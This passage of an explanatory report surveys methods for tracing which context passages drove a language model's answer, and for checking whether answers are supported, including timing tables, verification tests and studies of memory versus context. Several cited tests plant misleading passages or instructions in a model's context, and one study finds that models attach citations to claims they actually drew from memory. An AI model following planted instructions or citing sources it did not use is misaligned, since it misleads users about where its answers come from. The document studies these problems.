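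Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient for each attention head and scores a source by the weighted sum of the attention from the statement to that source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 training examples, removed random parts of each context 32 times, and chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted the changes in the statement's probability. This takes about 64,000 runs, but only once for each model. Attributing a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run. Compared with ContextCite at 32 runs per answer, AT2 takes less computation overall, including training, after about 2,000 answers.

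On Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 performed about as well as fitting a separate equation for each answer, which takes many runs of the model. This was true even when AT2's training examples came from a general collection of instructions instead of the task being tested.

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) needs no training. It averages attention over all the heads, with two adjustments. Within a passage, attention tends to collect on a few tokens, often punctuation marks, that seem to summarize the text around them, so AttnTrace scores each passage by only its five most-attended tokens. Between passages, attention spreads out when several of them push the model toward the same answer, so each gets a lower score than it would alone. AttnTrace corrects for this by scoring 30 random selections of 40% of the passages and averaging the results. Together, the 30 runs process as much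 text as 12 full-length ones.

### How long the methods take

The developers of TracLLM and AttnTrace timed ten methods with Llama-3.1-8B. For each question, they planted passages, usually five, that led the model to a wrong answer. Each method then returned the five passages it scored highest. The contexts were either 50 retrieved passages or long documents averaging 10,600 to 18,400 words, depending on the benchmark. The last column of the table gives the share of returned passages that were planted, as a range over six benchmarks.

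| Method | Model runs per answer | Seconds, 50 passages | Seconds, long document | Planted share of top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | One per passage, plus one | 19–33 | 182–464 | 17–34% |
| Each passage alone | One short run per passage | 2 | 4–5 | 74–98% |
| ContextCite | 500 in this test | 102–180 | 362–648 | 72–90% |
| TracLLM | Roughly 800–1,200, many of them short | 96–144 | 359–645 | 78–98% |
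| AT2 | At most one, after training | 1–2 | 3–4 | 60–95% |
| AttnTrace | 30, on 40% of the passages | 6–9 | 19–44 | 89–99% |
| ARC-JSD | One per sentence, plus one | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| AttriBoT | One per group, then one per sentence in the best groups | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

AttnTrace takes under 10 seconds on retrieved passages, while TracLLM usually takes over 100. AttnTrace takes 19 to 44 seconds on long documents, and TracLLM takes six to eleven minutes. The longest documents in these tests are a third as long as the lease.

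The test put some methods at a greater disadvantage than others. Wang and colleagues gave ContextCite 500 runs so that it would use about as much computation as TracLLM. If time is proportional to the number of runs, ContextCite would take about 26 seconds on the MuSiQue documents with 32 runs, compared with 22 for AttnTrace, though it would probably be less accurate than with 500. Leave-one-out does badly mainly because five planted passages supported the same wrong answer, so removing one left four others supporting it.

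Using each passage alone as the context takes almost no computation and finds nearly as many planted passages as TracLLM. But when Wang and colleagues planted pairs of texts that misled GPT-4o-mini only in combination, this method found 14% to 36% of them, while TracLLM found 91% to 95%.

AT2 did better on long documents, where 86% to 95% of the passages it returned were planted, than on retrieved passages, where 60% to 66% were. On retrieved passages, it did worse than a plain average of all the heads. Wang and colleagues suggest that the heads AT2 learned to rely on matter less for some tasks than for others. They developed the competing method, and they ran AT2 with its default settings, so further training might have helped.

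### Statements that come from other statements

All of these methods can return nothing useful when the model derives a statement from something it wrote earlier. Suppose the tenant's answer continued, "If you give notice on March 1, you can leave on April 30." The model could work this out from its own first sentence, which gives the 60 days. ContextCite computes the probability of a statement given the answer so far, so removing page 31 might barely change the new sentence's probability. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a person's age, which a model can calculate from a birth year it has just stated.

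The same thing happens on a larger scale in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Page 31 may influence a step that then influences the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore also tested AT2 on what they call thought attribution, which treats the sentences of the model's reasoning as sources. On DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, AT2 again performed about as well as methods that needed many runs. But a tenant who learns that the answer came from the model's fourth reasoning step still has to find out where that step came from.

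*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) automates that search in conversations where an agent uses tools. It applies an attribution method such as AT2 to the statement and keeps up to three of the highest-scoring earlier turns. If the agent wrote one of those turns, Tokengeist repeats the process on that turn. If the turn is the result of a tool call, Tokengeist moves to the turn in which the agent made the call and continues from there. Each branch of the search ends when it reaches text from the user or the system prompt.

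In one example, an airline agent tells a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". Ordinary attribution gives the highest score to the preceding turn, which only confirms the cancellation. Tokengeist traces the sentence to the agent's earlier decision that the customer was eligible, and then to the customer's health reason and the insurance record. A reader would need the health reason and the insurance record to check the refund, and the cancellation message wouldn't help.

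Tang and colleagues tested this on simulated airline and retail conversations, using open models with up to 8 billion parameters for the tracing. With the two strongest attention-based methods, ordinary attribution found 18% of the original sources on average, while Tokengeist found 87%. Tokengeist was less accurate at tracing the links between turns. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, its links matched the reference links with F1 scores of 40% to 63%. F1 combines the share of returned links that are correct with the share of correct links that are returned.

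GPT models drew the reference links, and people reviewed a sample. The researchers did not establish the links by removing turns and rerunning the agent, so the links record where information seems to have come from. An early mistake can also lead the trace down the wrong branch, and each further step requires at least one more run.

### When the model is closed

Most people use models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude through a company's service, which does not give them the attention weights or the probability the model assigns to a text they supply, so none of the methods above works in its usual form.

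One option is to have the closed model explain the answer. *GenerationPrograms* (Wan, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) gives GPT-4o the documents and a finished answer, and has it write a short program that rebuilds the answer by paraphrasing, compressing and merging particular sentences. Those sentences become the attribution. On a set of long-form questions, the method's sentence-level citations scored 47% on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 8% for prompting the model to attribute the answer. But the test used the benchmark's reference answers, which GPT-4o did not write, so it could not show which sentences influence GPT-4o's own answers. The program shows how someone could build the answer from the documents, which is useful for checking support, but the model may have reached its own answers in another way.

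Another option is to remove passages, have the closed model answer again, and measure how many words the new answer shares with the old one. This version of TracLLM worked well in Wang and colleagues' GPT-4o-mini test with pairs of planted texts. The method measures influence on the model that gave the original answer, but it requires a new answer for every run, and a rewording that keeps the meaning can be mistaken for a change in the answer.

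The cheapest way to trace a closed model's answer is to use an open model in its place. The tool gives the open model the same context and the closed model's answer, then scores passages using the open model's probabilities or attention. The best evidence for this method comes from AttnTrace, in which Wang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to trace answers by GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Haiku 3.5 and other closed models to instructions planted in long documents. Llama found 87% to 92% of the planted passages, compared with 93% when it traced its own answers. Removing the five highest-scoring passages reduced the share of cases in which GPT-5 gave the planted answer from 60% to zero, so those passages had influenced GPT-5.

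Planted instructions are unusually easy to trace, however, because each one spells out the wrong answer and almost any model would detect the connection. Tokengeist offers some evidence on more ordinary statements. When small open models traced conversations that GPT-4.1 had produced, the methods ranked in the same order as when the models traced their own conversations. This shows that a stand-in model can find where information appears in a conversation, but not how GPT-4.1 would have responded without that information.

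A stand-in is likely to give wrong results where the two models differ in what they have memorized or how well they read. Suppose a closed model has memorized the standard lease in the tenant's city and would have written "60 days" without page 31. A smaller model that hasn't memorized the lease would depend on the page, so the tool would report an influence that did not exist. The tool could also miss a real influence, as with the email sentence. If the stand-in read page 58 correctly and the closed model did not, removing the page might make the stand-in more likely to produce "by email". The page would then get a negative score, and the tenant would not see it.

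## Does reading the attributed passages separate right statements from wrong ones?

The gate depends on the hypothesis that a statement is less likely to be accurate when the sources that led to it do not support it. *Using ContextCite for LLM reliability* gives an example in which Mistral-7B, an open model, used a Wikipedia article on cacti to answer whether you can over-water a cactus. The model advised letting the soil dry out between waterings, "especially during the winter season". The sentences that ContextCite returned suggested that the model had confused the dormant winter season with the growing season, which is when the advice applies. A reader could have caught this mistake without reading the rest of the article. But ContextCite's developers picked the example to show what the tool can do, so it doesn't show how often the check works.

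### ContextCite's verification test

Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured this with Llama-3-8B, using 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, where the context is a Wikipedia article. The test had four steps:

1. Llama read the whole context and answered the question in a word or short phrase.
2. ContextCite ranked the sentences in the context by their influence on the answer, using 256 runs.
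3. Llama merged the question and its answer into a full sentence, such as "The capital of France is Paris."
4. Llama read only the k highest-ranked sentences and said, yes or no, whether one could conclude that sentence from them.

The verification score is the probability that Llama assigned to "yes" in the last step. For comparison, Cohen-Wang and colleagues repeated that step with the whole context. They used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well each set of scores separated right answers from wrong ones. This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

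The table shows how much AUROC changed when Llama saw only the top k sentences instead of the whole context.

| Sentences shown (k) | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5.0% | Not tested |
| 2 | +3.3% | Not tested |
| 4 | +1.4% | +2.5% |
| 8 | +1.5% | +4.8% |
| 16 | +1.2% | +3.3% |
| 32 | Not tested | +1.4% |
| 64 | Not tested | +1.2% |
| 128 | Not tested | −0.4% |

Narrowing the context helped at every setting except 128 sentences on Natural Questions. It didn't help there because the articles average 103 sentences, so showing 128 often meant showing the whole article.

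Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the improved scores substantially higher, but the largest gain is at most 0.05 on the AUROC scale, which means ranking the right answer above the wrong one in about five more of every 100 pairs. The scores were also low, ranging from roughly 0.56 to 0.66 on HotpotQA and from 0.66 to 0.74 on Natural Questions. Even at its best, Llama ranked a correct HotpotQA answer above a wrong one only about two times in three. A gate that relied on this score alone would pass many wrong answers or hold back many right ones.

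On HotpotQA, k = 1 gave the best separation, which is also puzzling. For that benchmark, Llama saw the full text of any document that contained a top-ranked sentence, so k = 1 meant one short document. The questions are meant to need more than one, so a careful reader often could not have inferred the answer from what Llama saw. In a related experiment, Llama answered the questions again from only the top-ranked sources, and with k = 1 its answers got slightly worse. When judging answers, Llama may have been responding to something looser than support, such as whether the document mentioned the answer at all.

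### What the test leaves open

A direct test of the hypothesis would have a reliable reader sort answers by whether their attributed sources support them, then compare how often each group is right. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge support, so their modest AUROC could be due to a weak hypothesis or to the model's errors in judging support.

The model that read the passages had also written the answers. If a model misreads page 58 of the lease as allowing tenants to use email, it may well misread it again when shown that page alone. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) cites earlier work which found that model judges tend to favor text they wrote themselves.

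The test also does not show that attribution itself helped. It compared the attributed passages only with the whole context, so an ordinary search for sentences similar to the answer might have done as well. To find out, someone would have to give the same reader equal amounts of text chosen by influence on the answer and by similarity to it.

The questions were easier to check than many real ones. Each answer was a short fact, every context fitted within about 7,700 tokens, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the Natural Questions examples that the article could answer. The results are therefore little evidence of how well the check would work on a summary of the lease, or on a pet deposit that the model invented. No people took part, so the study didn't test whether human readers do better with the same passages.

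It is also unclear whether current models need the narrowing. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Relying on memory alone, the models had macro F1 scores of roughly 0.1 to 0.3, according to *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center. Macro F1 gives equal weight to every rating a claim could receive. Models that could reason at length and search the web still did poorly, and giving them well-chosen evidence helped most. So capable models can still benefit when something else selects the evidence. But this is only indirect evidence about a tenant's question, because the alternative to selected evidence in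 the study was the open web rather than the rest of one lease.

### Automatic support checkers

A gate can use a reader other than the model that wrote the answer. Many programs judge whether a given source supports a given statement.

Entailment models are the lightest checkers and take little compute to run. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) explains that they treat the source as a premise and the statement as a hypothesis, then estimate whether the hypothesis follows. With page 58 as the premise and "A tenant can send notice by email" as the hypothesis, a good entailment model would report a contradiction. In 2019, however, researchers found that models trained on standard entailment datasets were poor at checking summaries. Newer small checkers such as MiniCheck therefore learn from synthetic examples of supported and unsupported claims.

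A model judge is a general language model instructed to do the same job. A typical prompt, from *ThinknCheck* (2026), tells the model to use only the facts in the document, write out brief reasoning, and finish with "YES" or "NO". *Jev-as-a-Judge* combines the two kinds of checker. Jev, the limited-output model, judges every claim, and a larger language model takes over when Jev's confidence is low. This can work even if the two are equally accurate overall, as long as they make different mistakes.

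A checker has to distinguish a source that supports a statement from one that merely covers the same subject. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a claim that the Taylor series is a finite sum, cited to a calculus textbook. The textbook page covers Taylor series, but the series is infinite. Someone who clicked the link and glanced at the heading would probably accept the claim.

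### How accurate are the checkers?

On short, well-defined checks, the best model judges agree with people about nine times in ten. *DocScope* (2026) compared model judges with human labels on whether individual facts were consistent with a long document. GPT-5.4 matched 90.8% of the labels and GPT-5.5 matched 90.7%. The human annotators' majority agreement rate was 91.8%, so a better judge might not score much higher. Judging cost about 1.6 cents per question with GPT-5.4 and 3.2 cents with GPT-5.5.

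Agreement was lower when a judge had to assess a whole response at once. *TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with human annotations of 450 Llama-2-7B responses from RAGTruth, a collection of answers, summaries and other texts that models wrote from supplied material. Claude agreed with the annotations 82% of the time on whether a response contained anything inconsistent with the material. A single wrong detail in a long response can change the correct verdict, and annotators may disagree about what counts as inconsistent.

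The same judge's accuracy can vary widely between tests. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), GPT-5.4 was 63% accurate at spotting one kind of hallucination in Chinese and 71% in English, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84% and 85%. Models that hallucinated less were also better at locating the faulty words, and the paper suggests that both skills draw on factual knowledge. That could partly explain why GPT-5.4 scored lower here than the 91% it reached when checking facts against documents, which requires less knowledge of the world.

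Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, argue that a score always depends on both the checker and the benchmark, and that scores from different benchmarks are usually not comparable. In one of their examples, the same prediction scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on whether annotators marked errors by character, word, name or sentence. People also disagree about where an error begins and ends. When Belikova and Rykov compared each annotator's markings on 154 texts with the majority view of the others, the F1 score was 0.29 if only identical stretches of text counted as a match and 0.65 if overlapping characters were counted. A gate should therefore probably flag whole sentences rather than try to pick out the wrong words.

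Some apparent mistakes by checkers are really problems with the benchmarks. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) uses three model judges to look for test items that are ambiguous or may be mislabeled.

Checkers still have difficulty with longer sources, even on the best-known leaderboard, LLM-AggreFact. It scores them by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims a checker passes and the share of unsupported claims it catches, so guessing earns 50%. On the part of the leaderboard that pairs claims from summaries with full-length news articles, the best score is 76.45%, according to *GauntletScore* (2026), and the next best is 70.1%. The six checkers with the highest averages across the whole leaderboard score 63.9% to 67.8% on these articles.

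The news articles that Cohen-Wang and colleagues sampled from CNN and the Daily Mail averaged 32 sentences, compared with about 2,400 in the lease. If checkers struggle with full articles because of their length, giving them only the attributed sentences should help. But the claims in these summaries may be subtler, or their labels less reliable, so we can't conclude from the low scores that length is the cause.

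Narrowing also creates a new way to fail, because the checker can't see a passage that the attribution tool missed. Suppose the tool returns everything needed for 90% of supported statements, and the checker passes 91% of those. Only about 82% of supported statements would then get through (0.90 × 0.91). More would get through if the checker sometimes approved statements without enough evidence.

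Even a perfect support checker would not show whether the model took a statement from the lease or from its training data. A statement that accurately repeated a false source would also pass.

### Detecting errors from inside the model

Other detectors examine how the model computed its answer instead of comparing the answer with the text. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that a model is more likely to contradict its context when it relies too little on that context and too much on memory.

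A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. Besides its attention heads, each layer contains a feed-forward network, which appears to store much of what the model learned in training. ReDeEP computes two quantities as the model writes:

- The external context score measures how similar the new token is in meaning to the context tokens that an attention head focused on.
- The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward network changed the model's prediction. ReDeEP reads off a set of word probabilities before and after the network acts, and calculates the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them.

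A weighted sum of these scores gives the risk of error, which rises with the knowledge score and falls with the context score:

risk = α × knowledge score − β × context score

In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had a higher average context score in responses that agreed with the context than in those that did not. Sun and colleagues also disturbed the components that ReDeEP relies on, which affected the model's ability to produce correct responses more than disturbing other components did. They found that the model often attended to the right text but lost the information before producing its output. High attention to page 31 therefore does not guarantee that the model used it correctly.

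TPA extends this approach from two contributions to seven. It divides each token's probability among the question, the supplied context, the earlier part of the answer, the most recent token, the feed-forward networks, the model's initial representation of that token, and a final rescaling step called LayerNorm.

To do this, TPA estimates the token's probability before and after each component acts. Suppose the estimate for "email" starts at 0.2, rises to 0.5 after the attention heads act, reaches 0.55 after a feed-forward network, and ends at 0.6 after LayerNorm. The contributions are 0.2, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05, which sum to the final probability. TPA then divides the attention heads' 0.3 according to how their attention was distributed. If there were only one head and 70% of its attention was on the lease, the lease would receive 0.21.

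A model can produce "the" without drawing on a document, but a number or name that doesn't come from the context is usually suspicious. TPA therefore averages the seven contributions separately for each of 18 parts of speech, which gives 126 numbers per response. A classifier trained on labeled responses uses these to make a prediction.

The table gives AUROC on RAGTruth, using the better of ReDeEP's two versions for each model. NoVo is a competing detector based on the strength of signals from selected attention heads.

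| Model that wrote the responses | ReDeEP | NoVo | TPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B | Not tested | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-8B | Not tested | 0.79 | 0.82 |

These scores are higher than those in the ContextCite experiment, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. TPA trains its classifier on labeled examples, while Llama received no training for its task. RAGTruth's labels reflect whether a response is consistent with the context, not whether it is true. The Qwen3 labels come from Claude Opus 4.6, the judge that agreed with people 82% of the time.

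Both papers also report results on Dolly, a much smaller dataset, but TPA's comparison there is unreliable. For Llama-2-7B, the TPA paper lists ReDeEP's AUROC as 0.51. The ReDeEP paper gives that AUROC as 0.79, and 0.51 matches a correlation it reports.

The main drawback for the tenant is that neither detector identifies a passage. TPA measures how much the lease as a whole contributed to a word, so it cannot point to page 58. It might also miss the email error, because a model that misreads a page still draws heavily on the context. Both detectors give one score for a whole response, so even after a correct warning, the tenant would still have to work out which of the three sentences was wrong.

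The detectors also need access to the model's internal calculations. TPA's signals vary between models: a large LayerNorm contribution to numbers suggests an error in Llama-2-7B but a correct response in Llama-2-13B. Extracting the features took about 20 seconds per response in the tested implementation.

*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) has a separate open model read the source and the answer, then uses that model's internal signals, so it does not need access to the model that wrote the answer. This makes more sense for judging whether the source supports the answer than whether it influenced it, because support does not depend on which model wrote the answer. On RAGTruth, a Llama analyzer with 3 billion parameters beat one with 8 billion, so a larger analyzer was not always better.

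*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets under the same conditions, mainly with four open models from the Llama and Qwen families. More access to internal signals raised the best achievable performance but did not improve detection consistently, and the results depended on the task and the model. A detector that works well on news summaries should therefore be tested again before anyone relies on it for leases.

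### How often do statements lack support?

A checker's usefulness depends partly on the base rate, the share of statements that have the fault before anyone checks them. Recent tests suggest that unsupported content is still common. *GauntletScore* reports results from a leaderboard run by the company Vectara, which asks models to summarize a supplied document. On October 22, 2026, hallucination rates ranged from 6.5% to 19.2% among the latest models from Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%, lower than any of these newer models, and Gemini 4 Argon's 12.1% was worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 7.0%.

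Long answers do worse on another benchmark, FACTS Grounding, in which automated judges assess whether a response stays within the documents provided. GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1%, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, so 30% to 38% of their responses did not pass. For retrieval systems on specialized subjects, *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* cites hallucination rates of 5% to 20%.

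These figures, except perhaps the last range, describe models on fixed test sets, not the products people use. An assistant that searches the web can also cite a page that does not support its sentence, and how often this happens will depend on what people ask and how well the search works. A company planning to use a gate would need to estimate that rate from a sample of its own answers.

Tests of detectors often use much higher rates of hallucination than occur in practice. In *LatentAudit* (2026), half of the 2,000 examples in each main dataset were hallucinations, created by replacing the retrieved text with text that contradicted it. A contradiction may be easier to spot than the small misreadings that models produce on their own. The even split also makes a detector's flags look more trustworthy than they would be in use.

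The relevant measure is precision, the share of flagged statements that are actually unsupported. Suppose a checker correctly judges 91% of supported statements and 91% of unsupported ones. If half of all statements are unsupported, its precision is 91%. If 19.2% are unsupported, the highest rate among Vectara's newest models, precision falls to 71%. At 6.5%, the lowest rate, it falls to 41%, so most flagged statements would actually be supported.

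## What does a low attribution score mean?

When no passage in the lease gets a high score for a statement, the model may have made the statement up. It may also have written something true from memory, or taken it from the lease, where the same fact appears on several pages. Suppose the tenant's answer also said, "You must pay a $300 pet deposit", and the lease never mentions one. An attribution tool could return no passages for either this sentence or the correct one about rent. A gate that held back every low-scoring statement would stop both, and the tenant couldn't tell from the scores which one was false.

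### Two passages that say the same thing

Suppose pages 31 and 90 of the lease both give the notice period. The model gives "60 days' written notice" a probability of 0.9 if either page is present and 0.1 if neither is.

Leave-one-out removes page 31, but page 90 is still there, so the probability stays at 0.9 and page 31 scores ln(0.9 / 0.9) = 0. Page 90 scores 0 for the same reason. Neither page appears to matter, though removing both would make the model very unlikely to write the statement.

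ContextCite's fit over random subsets does better, because about a quarter of its runs drop both pages. In runs with page 31, the logit is always 2.2. In runs without it, page 90 is present half the time, so the logit is 2.2 in half of them and −2.2 in the other half, which averages to 0. Page 31's weight is the difference between the two averages, 2.2, and page 90's is the same. Each weight is half the 4.4 that page 31 would have had as the only source.

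Each copy's credit shrinks quickly as the number of copies grows. By the same calculation, three copies would get 1.1 each and four would get 0.55. With four copies, only one run in sixteen drops them all, so a fit based on 32 runs would include about two that show the effect. A fact that the lease repeats often can therefore look less influential than one it states once.

What the model learned in training makes this worse. If it had learned that 60 days was standard in the tenant's city, it might give the statement a probability of 0.85 without either page. Leave-one-out would still score both pages 0, and the fit would give each only about 0.2.

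Running the model once more with the whole lease removed helps to separate these cases. The table also includes a fabricated statement that the model would be just as likely to write without the lease.

| Where the statement comes from | Leave-one-out | Random-subset fit | Probability without the lease | Does the lease support it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One page | 2.2 | 4.4 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Two pages that agree | 0 each | 2.2 each | 0.1 | Yes |
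| Two pages that agree, and memory | 0 each | 0.2 each | 0.85 | Yes |
| Fabrication | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | No |

If the statement is still highly probable without the lease, duplication can't be the whole explanation. But this doesn't show whether the model remembered something true or made it up, since it would have written the statement without the lease in both cases. Someone has to search the lease for support to find out.

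### How often do documents repeat themselves?

The material people give these models often repeats information. Documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap, as *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) points out, and long reports repeat their main figures in summaries and appendices.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often a document repeats a needed fact outside the passage marked as correct. They used two benchmarks of questions about long documents with charts and tables. On one, 19.5% of questions depended on a fact repeated this way. On the other, 28% of questions came with an unmarked passage that was enough to supply a required fact. Claude did the labeling, and two people who independently checked 60 questions found that it had missed some copies. Correcting for this would raise both figures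 to about a third, though the correction rests on only 15 questions per benchmark. Fourteen of 26 questions about financial reports involved a copy, compared with 4% of questions about tutorial slides.

The researchers then covered passages with gray boxes to see whether models could still answer. Each six-page input included at least one copy of the fact. When they covered only the marked passage, 76% to 94% of previously correct answers stayed correct. When they covered every copy they knew of, 20% to 53% stayed correct. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest figure in both ranges, so duplication also affects recent models. However, each model had only 25 to 32 of these questions, and some answers stayed correct because the value was still visible in a chart or logo.

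Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite on the same pages with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. On average, the marked passage ranked about third when it was the only source of the fact and thirteenth when there were copies. With copies, it received about a third of a single source's score, and all the copies together received about as much as a single source. This roughly matches the arithmetic above for two or three copies.

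These results suggest that a system that treats an unchanged answer as a bad sign may withhold many correct answers. EVICT, a method for questions about document images, covers the region that a model cites and withholds the answer if the answer stays the same. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B had always cited the marked passage, this rule would have withheld 86% of its correct answers when there was another copy of the fact, and 16% when there wasn't.

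The obvious remedy is to find the copies and remove them together. Yuan and colleagues had a model write down the fact in a passage, search for other passages that might state it, and check each one. Covering every passage it accepted cut the survival rate for three open models from 76–86% to 32–38%. Across whole documents, the search found only about half of the pages with copies. Even if it found them all, removing them would show only that the answer depends on the fact. If pages 31 and 90 both state the fact, no pattern of removals can show which one the model read. The tenant doesn't need to know, because either page is enough to check the sentence.

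### When the model already knows the answer

The effect of memory is harder to test, because nobody outside the companies that train these models knows exactly what is in them. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* gets around this by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B (training them further) on a collection of cybersecurity texts to teach them new facts. Llama's accuracy on multiple-choice questions asked without any context rose from 42% to 77%, and Qwen3-8B's from 54% to 97%.

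For each of 1,987 questions, one study assembled a context of six passages, three from the models' training texts and three from similar texts that the models had not trained on. It devised four measures to compare ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley before and after fine-tuning. TokenShapley scores passages using the model's internal representations.

| Measure | What it tests | Result |
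|---|---|---|
| Base-model context attribution score | Whether the top passages are both enough to answer correctly and needed to do so | 0.13–0.70 |
| Cross-model consistency | Whether the passages rank in the same order before and after fine-tuning | 0.34–0.56 |
| Attribution preservation score | A combination of the two measures above | 0.20–0.48 |
| Source separation precision | Whether scores reveal which passages the model had trained on | At most 0.52, where chance is 0.5 |

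The attribution score combines sufficiency and necessity, both measured against the gain in accuracy from supplying all six passages instead of none. Sufficiency is the share of this gain that the top passages provide alone, and necessity is the share that disappears when they are removed. The score is the square root of the product of these two shares. With Qwen3-32B, TracLLM's top three passages provided the whole gain alone, but removing them eliminated only 44% of it, so the score was √(1.00 × 0.44), or 0.66. The other three passages must have contained much of the same information, so duplication affected this test as well.

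After fine-tuning, scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM shifted lower, while TokenShapley's barely changed. The researchers treat such shifts as a failure because, in their view, a passage contributes the same knowledge whether or not the model already has it. This standard is reasonable for a tool meant to find supporting evidence. But if influence means a change in the probability of a statement, the lower scores are correct, because the model depends less on the passage once it knows the fact. They don't show that the passage fails to support the statement.

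The source separation result is also limited evidence about whether a particular answer came from memory. The test labeled a passage as known, meaning the model had trained on it, if its score was low. But the test used only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without context, so all six passages might have almost no influence. A method that correctly reported this would label all six as known, get half of them wrong, and score 0.5. The result does show that these scores can't be used to sort passages into known and new.

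### Changing a fact to see which answer comes back

A more direct test is to make the passage contradict the model's memory. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) chose a number, usually a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it with a false value throughout the passages and asked the question again. They classed the claim as coming from the passages if the new answer gave the false value, and from memory if it repeated the original.

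For example, the passages about *Smokey and the Bandit* falsely dated the film to 1952, but Qwen2.5-7B still dated it to 1977 and cited three of the passages. But when the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, the model wrote that Apple released it on June 29, 1967.

The main test used 800 questions, with five retrieved passages each, on five sizes of Qwen2.5 and on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Context claims with a citation |
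|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The two smallest models often failed to follow the citation format. The other four models attached citations to claims from memory about as often as to claims from the passages, so a citation is almost no evidence of where a claim came from.

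The share of claims from memory rose with model size within the Qwen family, but Llama's share was nearly twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size. Nobody has run this test on models as large as those most people use, so extending the trend to them would be a guess.

The rates also depend on how far the false date is from the true one. The table uses changes of 18 to 40 years. With changes of two to five years, the rate fell from 8.2% to 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 13.3% to 8.5% for Qwen2.5-14B. With changes of 120 years or more, it rose to 16.3% and 17.6%. If a passage dates the iPhone to the 1850s, a model may have processed the passage but given a different date because the 1850s is implausible. Abbas and colleagues therefore describe the quantity as resistance to contradicting evidence. The figures for small changes are probably the best estimates of how often a model answers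 from memory.

An earlier version of the test counted far more answers as coming from memory because of an easy mistake. It changed the text of each passage but not its title. When a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" had text that gave the year as 2029, the model could still read the true year in the title, and the test counted that answer as coming from memory. In 31% to 95% of the supposed memory cases, depending on the model and dataset, the true value was still visible in a title or in the question. Correcting this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

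Larger models may also detect the tampering. In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B's answer gave the false value but also included the true one and a warning that the source looked wrong. When the source gave 2029 as the year the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, the model repeated the date and added that it could be an error. The test counts these answers as coming from the context. Excluding them would raise the model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20%.

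The rates should also be treated as approximate for other reasons. The researchers discarded 19% to 24% of cases because the answer gave neither value, and the test covers only claims with numbers. Three people judged 120 of Qwen2.5-14B's answers without seeing the automatic labels, and their majority view matched the labels 83% of the time. In most disagreements, the test had classed the answer as coming from the context, but the judges thought it came from memory.

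### Can a score detect an answer from memory?

Changing a fact and asking again is too slow to do for every claim, so Abbas and colleagues checked whether quicker methods could predict the result. The table shows how well each method separated memory claims from context claims.

| Method | AUROC, average of six models |
|---|---|
| Compare the model's predictions at the disputed number, with and without the context | 0.79 |
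| Compare the probability of the whole sentence, with and without the context | 0.67–0.70 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.61 |
| Entailment model | 0.51 |
| ContextCite with 64 runs | 0.507, on Qwen2.5-7B only |

ContextCite did no better than guessing, but its score is not comparable with the average for leave-one-out. On the same model, leave-one-out scored 0.541, and the comparison at the disputed number scored about 0.78. Neither ContextCite nor leave-one-out was designed for this task, and because the five retrieved passages often repeat each other, removing one or even several may not change the answer, whichever source it came from.

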